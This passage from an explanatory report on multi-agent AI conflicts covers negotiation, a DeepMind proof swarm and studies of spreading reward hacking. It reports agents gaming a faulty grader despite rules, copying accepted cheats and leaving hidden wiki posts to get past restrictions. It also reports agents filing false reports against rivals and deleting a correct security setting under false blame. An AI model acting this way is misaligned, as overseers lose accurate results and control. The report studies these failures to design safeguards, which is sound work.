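Direct negotiation beat the fixed procedure by only 0.04 for each agent. Poudel and colleagues found that it missed the fewest opportunities for mutual gain, but its results varied most and often favoured one side. More structure made the results steadier and fairer, but somewhat less efficient. The researchers judged fairness by how evenly individual trials turned out. The averages don't show this gain in fairness, because the gap between the two agents' averages was widest with the mediator.

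In one sample trial of each method, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. Under the fixed procedure, the agents hadn't agreed after ten rounds, partly because the resilience agent refused to let the batteries discharge, so the program imposed its latest compromise. With this kind of default, an agent can't prevent a settlement by refusing to compromise. Anthropic's older models often failed to reach a settlement in four hours.

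The fixed procedure also depends on honest opening proposals. In a dispute over the battery alone, a cost agent that wanted 3 units but claimed to want 6 would move the halfway point from 0 to 1.5 in its favour. Its objective is private, so the other side couldn't detect the exaggeration. In the experiment, the agents took their opening proposals from a tool that calculated what was best for them.

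### Settling a conflict without talking

Agents that share a goal may not need to negotiate at all. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, placed two to six simulated robots on a grid with an equal number of destinations. The robots had to reach different destinations, and the team wanted the last one to arrive as early as possible. Each robot's agent ranked the destinations and shared its ranking once. If several wanted the same destination, they followed this procedure:

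1. Each agent privately names the robot that should get it. The agents run on the same model, have the same information and know that the others do too.
2. If they all name the same robot, it gets the destination and the others go elsewhere.
3. If they don't, they wait one step and try again, with the robots listed in reverse order.
4. If they still disagree, they wait another step and a program picks one of them at random.

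For comparison, the researchers replayed each test with the same rankings but always gave the disputed destination to the robot with the lowest number.

Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from destination G and 5 from H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both want G. The fixed rule gives it to robot 1, so robot 2 must walk 8 steps to H. If robot 2 gets G instead, robot 1 reaches H in 5 steps and the team finishes 3 steps sooner. A random draw would take 6.5 steps on average, or 8.5 with the two steps spent waiting, which is slightly worse than the fixed rule's 8.

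Across seven models, the tests produced 8,511 conflicts, 82 per cent of them between two agents.

| Model | Agreed on the first try | Needed a random draw | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, agents' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
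| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The agents' own choices beat the fixed rule on average for every model, and the number of runs that hit the 100-step limit fell from 37 to 9. The best possible assignment would have taken 13.17 steps. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test negotiation, but with the Gemma models it could have saved at most about 0.6 steps.

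Agreement alone didn't make a team fast. Qwen's agents agreed on nearly 96 per cent of conflicts, but their rankings caused more than twice as many conflicts as either Gemma model's did. Llama 3.2 3B found the best possible result in fewer runs with the agents' choices (135) than with the fixed rule (145).

Similarity between copies of a model weakens a vote, but it helps here because the agents only have to make the same choice. This approach may work less well between different models, which the study didn't test. Similarity also can't replace a shared goal. The three agents on Anthropic's server were copies of one model too, but each had orders that only its own language could satisfy.

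### When a simple rule is enough

A rule works well without discussion when the losing agent has something else useful to do. In a programming project described by Anthropic, each agent claims a task by writing a file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control software accepts the first claim, and the other agent has to choose again. This method wouldn't have resolved the language conflict, because the two losing agents would have had no other program to migrate.

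When the options differ greatly in value, a good rule has to reflect what the people in charge want. In another of Paliskara's experiments, four users each wanted a code change included in a software release, but there wasn't enough time to test them all. The agents could talk to each other, but they achieved only 81 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 per cent with Sonnet 5. When the researchers told the agents the release manager's order of priority, and a lead agent announced at the start which change to drop, both models reached 97 per cent. A single agent acting for all four users had reached 92 per cent with Opus 5 and 93 per cent with Sonnet 5.

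Opus 5 did about as well with only the priority order and no lead. Sonnet 5 agents could also do without a lead if instructed to drop the last change. The agents had lacked a decision about priorities, and once they had one, more discussion would have added little. The results with a lead come from just five runs of each of three scenarios.

A rule can also protect whoever loses a dispute. In a simulated clinic with no free appointments, each urgent patient's agent could take a routine patient's slot, but the run counted as a success only if the routine patient got a new slot. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases, and in 95.3 per cent when they were instructed to always find urgent patients a same-day appointment, act on relevant information from any caller, and finish booking before ending the call.

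If the claims are equally strong and nobody has set a priority, a random draw is quicker than negotiation, gives each side the same chance, and doesn't reward the agent that argues best. Every agent must see the same draw, because two agents tossing separate coins would name the same winner only half the time. A draw among the three languages would have been fairer than a contest designed by the Rust agent, but the agents would still have needed their users' permission to accept the draw's result.

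### When to stop and ask a person

Suppose that migrating the program to the wrong language would waste nine hours of a developer's time. If the agents can only guess which user has priority, they will choose wrongly two times in three and waste six hours on average. A question that takes a manager ten minutes is well worth asking. In the robots' case, a wrong choice wastes a few steps in a task that takes about 14, and a person's answer would probably arrive too late to help.

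An agent therefore has good reason to stop if continuing would undo another person's work, or if the proposed settlement would change what its own user asked for. It should also stop before doing anything irreversible. In a further experiment, Paliskara and colleagues had agents arrange group orders and bookings for several users, one of whom had made a specific request. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in about a third to a half of runs, that agent placed the order before reading it. The researchers reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these cases then succeeded, compared with 46 per cent in a plain rerun. Giving one agent sole control of the order did little better than the plain rerun.

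*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends consulting people when their judgement would change the decision, and leaving checks to software when it is faster and more reliable. It found no general protocol for agents to request and verify human work across organisations, so each system needs its own rules for whom an agent should contact and what happens until that person replies. On Anthropic's server, the agents could have stopped changing the Python version while they waited for a reply.

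The question also has to reach the right people. If each agent had asked only its own user whether to continue, all three users might have said yes, and the conflict would have resumed. The agents needed to send one message to all three users, or to someone with authority over all three, setting out the instructions and explaining why they couldn't all be carried out.

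## A hundred proof-writing agents and complaints nobody answered

Asking a person for help doesn't settle a dispute if nobody reads the request. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and others, September 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which some agents submitted false mathematical proofs. About a quarter of the agents refused to join in, and many of them raised objections. They were right, but the false proofs stood.

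The researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The problems ranged from simple ones to conjectures that nobody had proved, according to Clark (2026) in issue 472 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*. A program graded each submission. The agents could send each other direct messages, post on a public board and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. They also had a channel for reporting bugs and grievances. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit.

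### 37 real proofs and 34 false ones

The run started at 11:18. By 12:15, the agents had properly solved 37 problems. The grader had a flaw, which an agent called prover-theta then discovered. By 12:43, the grader had accepted false proofs for all 34 remaining problems. The agents fell into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
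| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used the flaw |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned others, filed reports or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The agents that switched to cheating gave several reasons. Some had watched false proofs pass without penalty, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others pointed to the competition. Each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent that began a half-hour proof at 12:15 would have found the problem closed before it finished. Some agents gave up on real proofs only after cheats had repeatedly beaten them to a problem.

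The false proofs spread through the shared library. Agents looking there for useful techniques found files the grader had accepted, worked out how they had passed, and copied the method into their own notes. Other agents used the library to discover the cheating. Prover-beta read the same files, saw that they contained no real mathematics, and told three other agents. Prover-rho built a test that confirmed the flaw, decided not to exploit it, and posted a public warning.

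The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that cutting off communication would have removed this audit without preventing the cheating. A ban might not have stopped the agents from communicating, either. Clark reports that OpenAI agents allowed to read the internet but not write to it found a way to leave messages on an obscure German wiki. They made some 18,000 posts, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

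### Why correct objections changed nothing

Unlike many disputes over validity, this one was easy to resolve, because anyone could open a disputed file and repeat prover-rho's test. Objectors also outnumbered cheats, 24 to 14. But the system settled each problem as soon as the grader accepted a proof, and the agents could not reopen it after that.

Nobody read the complaints channel during the run. The agents had no way to contest a claim, remove a false proof from the library or penalise its author. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several objectors, and even some of the converts, proposed fixes to the grader that only the organisers could make. Prover-beta went on strike, but a boycott by honest agents only leaves more problems for the cheats to claim.

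According to The Next Web, the researchers saw the same behaviour in other runs. But they had not set out to study cheating, and neither account describes a comparison run in which somebody answered the complaints. Objections without any power failed in this experiment, but it does not show which powers would have been enough.

### What agents do after seeing a cheat accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) directly tested how accepted cheats influence agents, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests it could see accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program return that wrong answer.

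Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. A program usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat and changed one thing at a time, such as its label.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

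Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection against further cheating. When the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the record cheated.

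Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may work as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same code more often with that label. The record of the cheat also shows agents code that passes the faulty test, which every honest program fails. That code still works after a reviewer rejects it, and the labels in these experiments changed whether copying it seemed permitted without hiding it from the agents.

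Cheating can spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each network, and showed each agent the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

Warnings helped most when they came before a cheat was accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one labelled "accepted". This may partly explain why the warnings in DeepMind's swarm had so little effect, since the grader had accepted each false proof before any other agent saw it in the library.

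### How far the two studies agree

In both studies, agents received written instructions not to cheat, but some ignored them after seeing that cheating worked. Both studies also had honest agents that correctly identified the problem but failed to stop it.

The share of agents that give in differs between the two studies. If 62 of DeepMind's agents never noticed the flaw, then 14 of the 38 that did went on to cheat. That is 37 per cent, far below the 94 per cent in Vaid's teams. The studies used different models, and Vaid's own results range from nearly every agent cheating to none. The ranking of models isn't stable either. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats from teammates.

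The incentives also differed. DeepMind's agents competed for a shrinking pool of problems, and an honest proof could earn credit as long as its problem was still open. Vaid's agents had no such competition, but an honest program could never pass. Vaid's experiments therefore did not test the pressure from unfair competition that the converts complained about.

### Ostrom's rules for a shared resource

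Paglieri and colleagues don't think a better grader is enough, because agents can find flaws faster than people can repair them. They turn instead to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems without exhausting them.

Ostrom identified eight features of lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) lists them, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) explains several. The community knows who may use the resource. Its rules suit local conditions, and the people bound by them can help change them. Members monitor one another, penalties grow with the seriousness of the offence, and members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Outside authorities recognise the community's right to organise itself, and large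 systems are governed in several layers.

DeepMind's swarm had monitoring, because every agent could read the library. It had no working penalties, no way to settle disputes and no way for agents to change the rules. According to Clark, the researchers say the system needed graduated sanctions and conflict resolution in particular.

Reading proofs doesn't deplete a library the way fishing depletes a fishery. The pool of open problems did run out, though, and false proofs made the library's contents unreliable.

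### An objection procedure, step by step

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, adapts some of Ostrom's principles to a knowledge base that agents write and review. With some changes, the protocol could have worked for the proof library as follows:

1. An agent files an objection. Johnson lets established agents object before an entry is accepted, but only highly rated ones may dispute it afterwards. The swarm used up all 71 problems in 85 minutes, too little time for most agents to earn a rating, so there any agent should be able to object, up to a fixed number of times.
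2. The objector supplies evidence. It names the file, gives a reason and attaches a test that others can run, as prover-rho could have done.
3. The system suspends the disputed work. It withholds the author's credit and reopens the problem, but deletes nothing. It also suspends other files that use the same flaw, so that agents don't have to file 34 separate objections.
4. A new panel decides. Johnson excludes the original reviewers, keeps votes secret until voting ends, and requires more support to retract an entry than to accept it. For a proof, the panel can run a checker that doesn't have the alleged flaw.
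5. The system applies a penalty. Johnson's range from a warning through limits on activity to a ban. An agent that seems to be malfunctioning first goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less.
6. Either side can appeal. An arbiter examines whether the process was fair, and a person takes over if the parties contest that ruling too. Johnson limits how often agents can dispute the same entry, so the argument has to end.

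The third step requires a difficult choice about who can see a disputed entry. Johnson keeps ordinary disputed entries visible and hides only those that might cause immediate harm. Vaid's results suggest also hiding suspected cheats from agents still working on the problems, since many agents copied cheats even when they were marked as rejected. Nobody has tested whether this stops cheats from spreading, and hiding the file from everyone would prevent audits like prover-beta's. A designer could restrict access to the objector, the author and the panel.

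The fourth step needs judges willing to rule against a fellow agent. Kahn's report on inflated reviews suggests that a panel of models may be lenient if it knows its verdict could get another model shut down.

Software has to enforce the penalty in the fifth step, because an agent that forgets a warning can't learn from it. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses notices to tell agents each round whether they are clear, under review, penalised or rehabilitated, and how to recover their standing. Starting an agent afresh may also help. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The notes would need checking, however, because an agent can pass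 on a cheat through them, as Prover-theta could have done when it saved its discovery in its memory for future runs.

Timing matters as much as the steps. Johnson suggests leaving new entries open to objection for three to six hours, which is longer than the swarm took to use up every problem. Even a short wait before closing a problem would have let warnings arrive before acceptance, when Vaid found them most effective. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes treating finished work as provisional, and withholding payment, until somebody verifies it.

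Johnson tested parts of the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents of seven behavioural types. In a moderately hostile setting, 82.6 per cent of the entries the protocol accepted were good, compared with 79.1 per cent under a majority vote. In a more hostile setting, the figures were 80.7 and 74.0 per cent. Keeping votes secret contributed most. The simulation did not use the penalties or the limits on disputes, which the swarm most obviously lacked.

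### When the objection is false

An agent that can suspend others' work can use that power to obstruct a rival. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents competing to market products, serve chatbot users or catch fish from a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first every reported agent was removed immediately. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting.

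In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed many false reports, and the system removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. Their reports were mostly accurate in the fishing setting, where removing a rival that overfished protected the reporter's own catch. In the other two settings, removing any rival helped the reporter.

Having a small language model check each report made the system better at telling the two groups apart in all 12 combinations of setting and opponent. But an agent whose report failed the check could file another. Removing any agent whose report failed worked very well against some opponents, but in one case it did worse than chance because honest agents and the checker both make mistakes.

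The most reliable method gives each reporter a reputation. If *v* of its reports have passed the check and *f* have failed, and the penalty factor is 3, its reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The system checks an accused agent once the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to two thirds. A new agent starts with a reputation of two thirds, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. After one failed report, its reputation drops to one third, and it needs six successful reports to get back to two thirds. After two failures it needs 18, and after three it needs 36. An agent therefore can't keep its influence by mixing true and false reports. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, though it still removed some honest agents.

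All of these methods depend on checking whether a report is true, and that check has to be independent of the decision the report challenges. The original grader in DeepMind's experiment had accepted all 34 false proofs, so it would have rejected every correct objection to them. If the organisers had used that grader to identify false reports and removed the agents who filed them, they would have removed the whistleblowers.

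*Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a deposit that an agent loses if the system rejects its report. This discourages false reports but also uncertain ones. Suppose an agent gains one point if its report is accepted and loses three if it is rejected. Reporting gains points on average only if the agent is more than 75 per cent sure the report will be accepted, so an agent that is 60 per cent sure has a reason to keep quiet about what is probably a real error. The deposit also works only on agents that respond to such incentives.

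A false objection can lead an agent to damage its own work before any panel meets. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, let agents reach a correct result and then falsely blamed that result for a later problem. The agents had records supporting their work but could not check the facts that would have settled the matter, so they should have left the work alone and asked for evidence. Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in 12.5 to 60.1 per cent of runs. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a website's security certificate setting after recognising that this would take the site's secure service offline.

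Telling agents not to undo verified work without new, checkable evidence cut the damage rate for two of the models from 41.9 to 13.2 per cent. Software that blocked irreversible actions when an agent seemed to be giving in reduced the rate to 10.8 per cent. All the accusations were false, so the experiment can't show how often these safeguards would block a justified correction, as a similar instruction did in Basta's study. The results do support suspending disputed work instead of asking its author to repair or delete it straight away.

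### When the agents have different owners

DeepMind ran every agent in the swarm, so it could have reopened a problem or cancelled credit at any time. If the agents had instead belonged to ten universities competing for prize money, one university's agent could still have shown that another's proof was false, but its owner could not have cancelled the prize or suspended the rival's agent. A neutral panel would also have been hard to find, because every university would have had a stake in the verdict.

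In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that organisations settle such matters before their agents meet. Their agreement should name arbitrators, state what counts as evidence and allow time to cancel important commitments. It should also define its terms. If one university took "proved" to mean that the grader accepted a file, and another took it to mean that the mathematics is sound, each could in good faith accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

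The organisations also need a shared log in which each signs the records of its own agents. Agents need identities tied to their owners, since a banned agent could otherwise return under a new name.

Current protocols offer little of this. According to *MPAC* (2026), they cover an agent calling a tool or an orchestrator delegating work, but not agents that have independent owners and no shared authority over them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

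*SARC* (2026) rejects letting agents negotiate a conflict between rules in ordinary language, because nobody could audit the outcome. It requires either a precedence rule set in advance or a referral to people. That requirement suits the clash between Rust, Go and TypeScript, where an objection procedure would have found nothing invalid. By contrast, a panel can determine whether a proof is sound by running a checker and publishing the result.

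When agents belong to different organisations, penalties may have to come from the organisations that deal with the offender. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that, once someone has verified a breach, each of these organisations restricts its dealings with the agent in proportion to the breach and lifts the restrictions after the agent's owner has put things right. The penalty attaches to a legal person, so it can still work if the agent remembers nothing.

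Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can contest or undo an agreement with each other only at human speed. The swarm produced 34 false proofs in less than half an hour, and an arbitrator might need weeks to rule on them. The universities could therefore hold the prize money until the time for objections had passed, because once they paid it, they would have to rely on the winner or a court to get it back.
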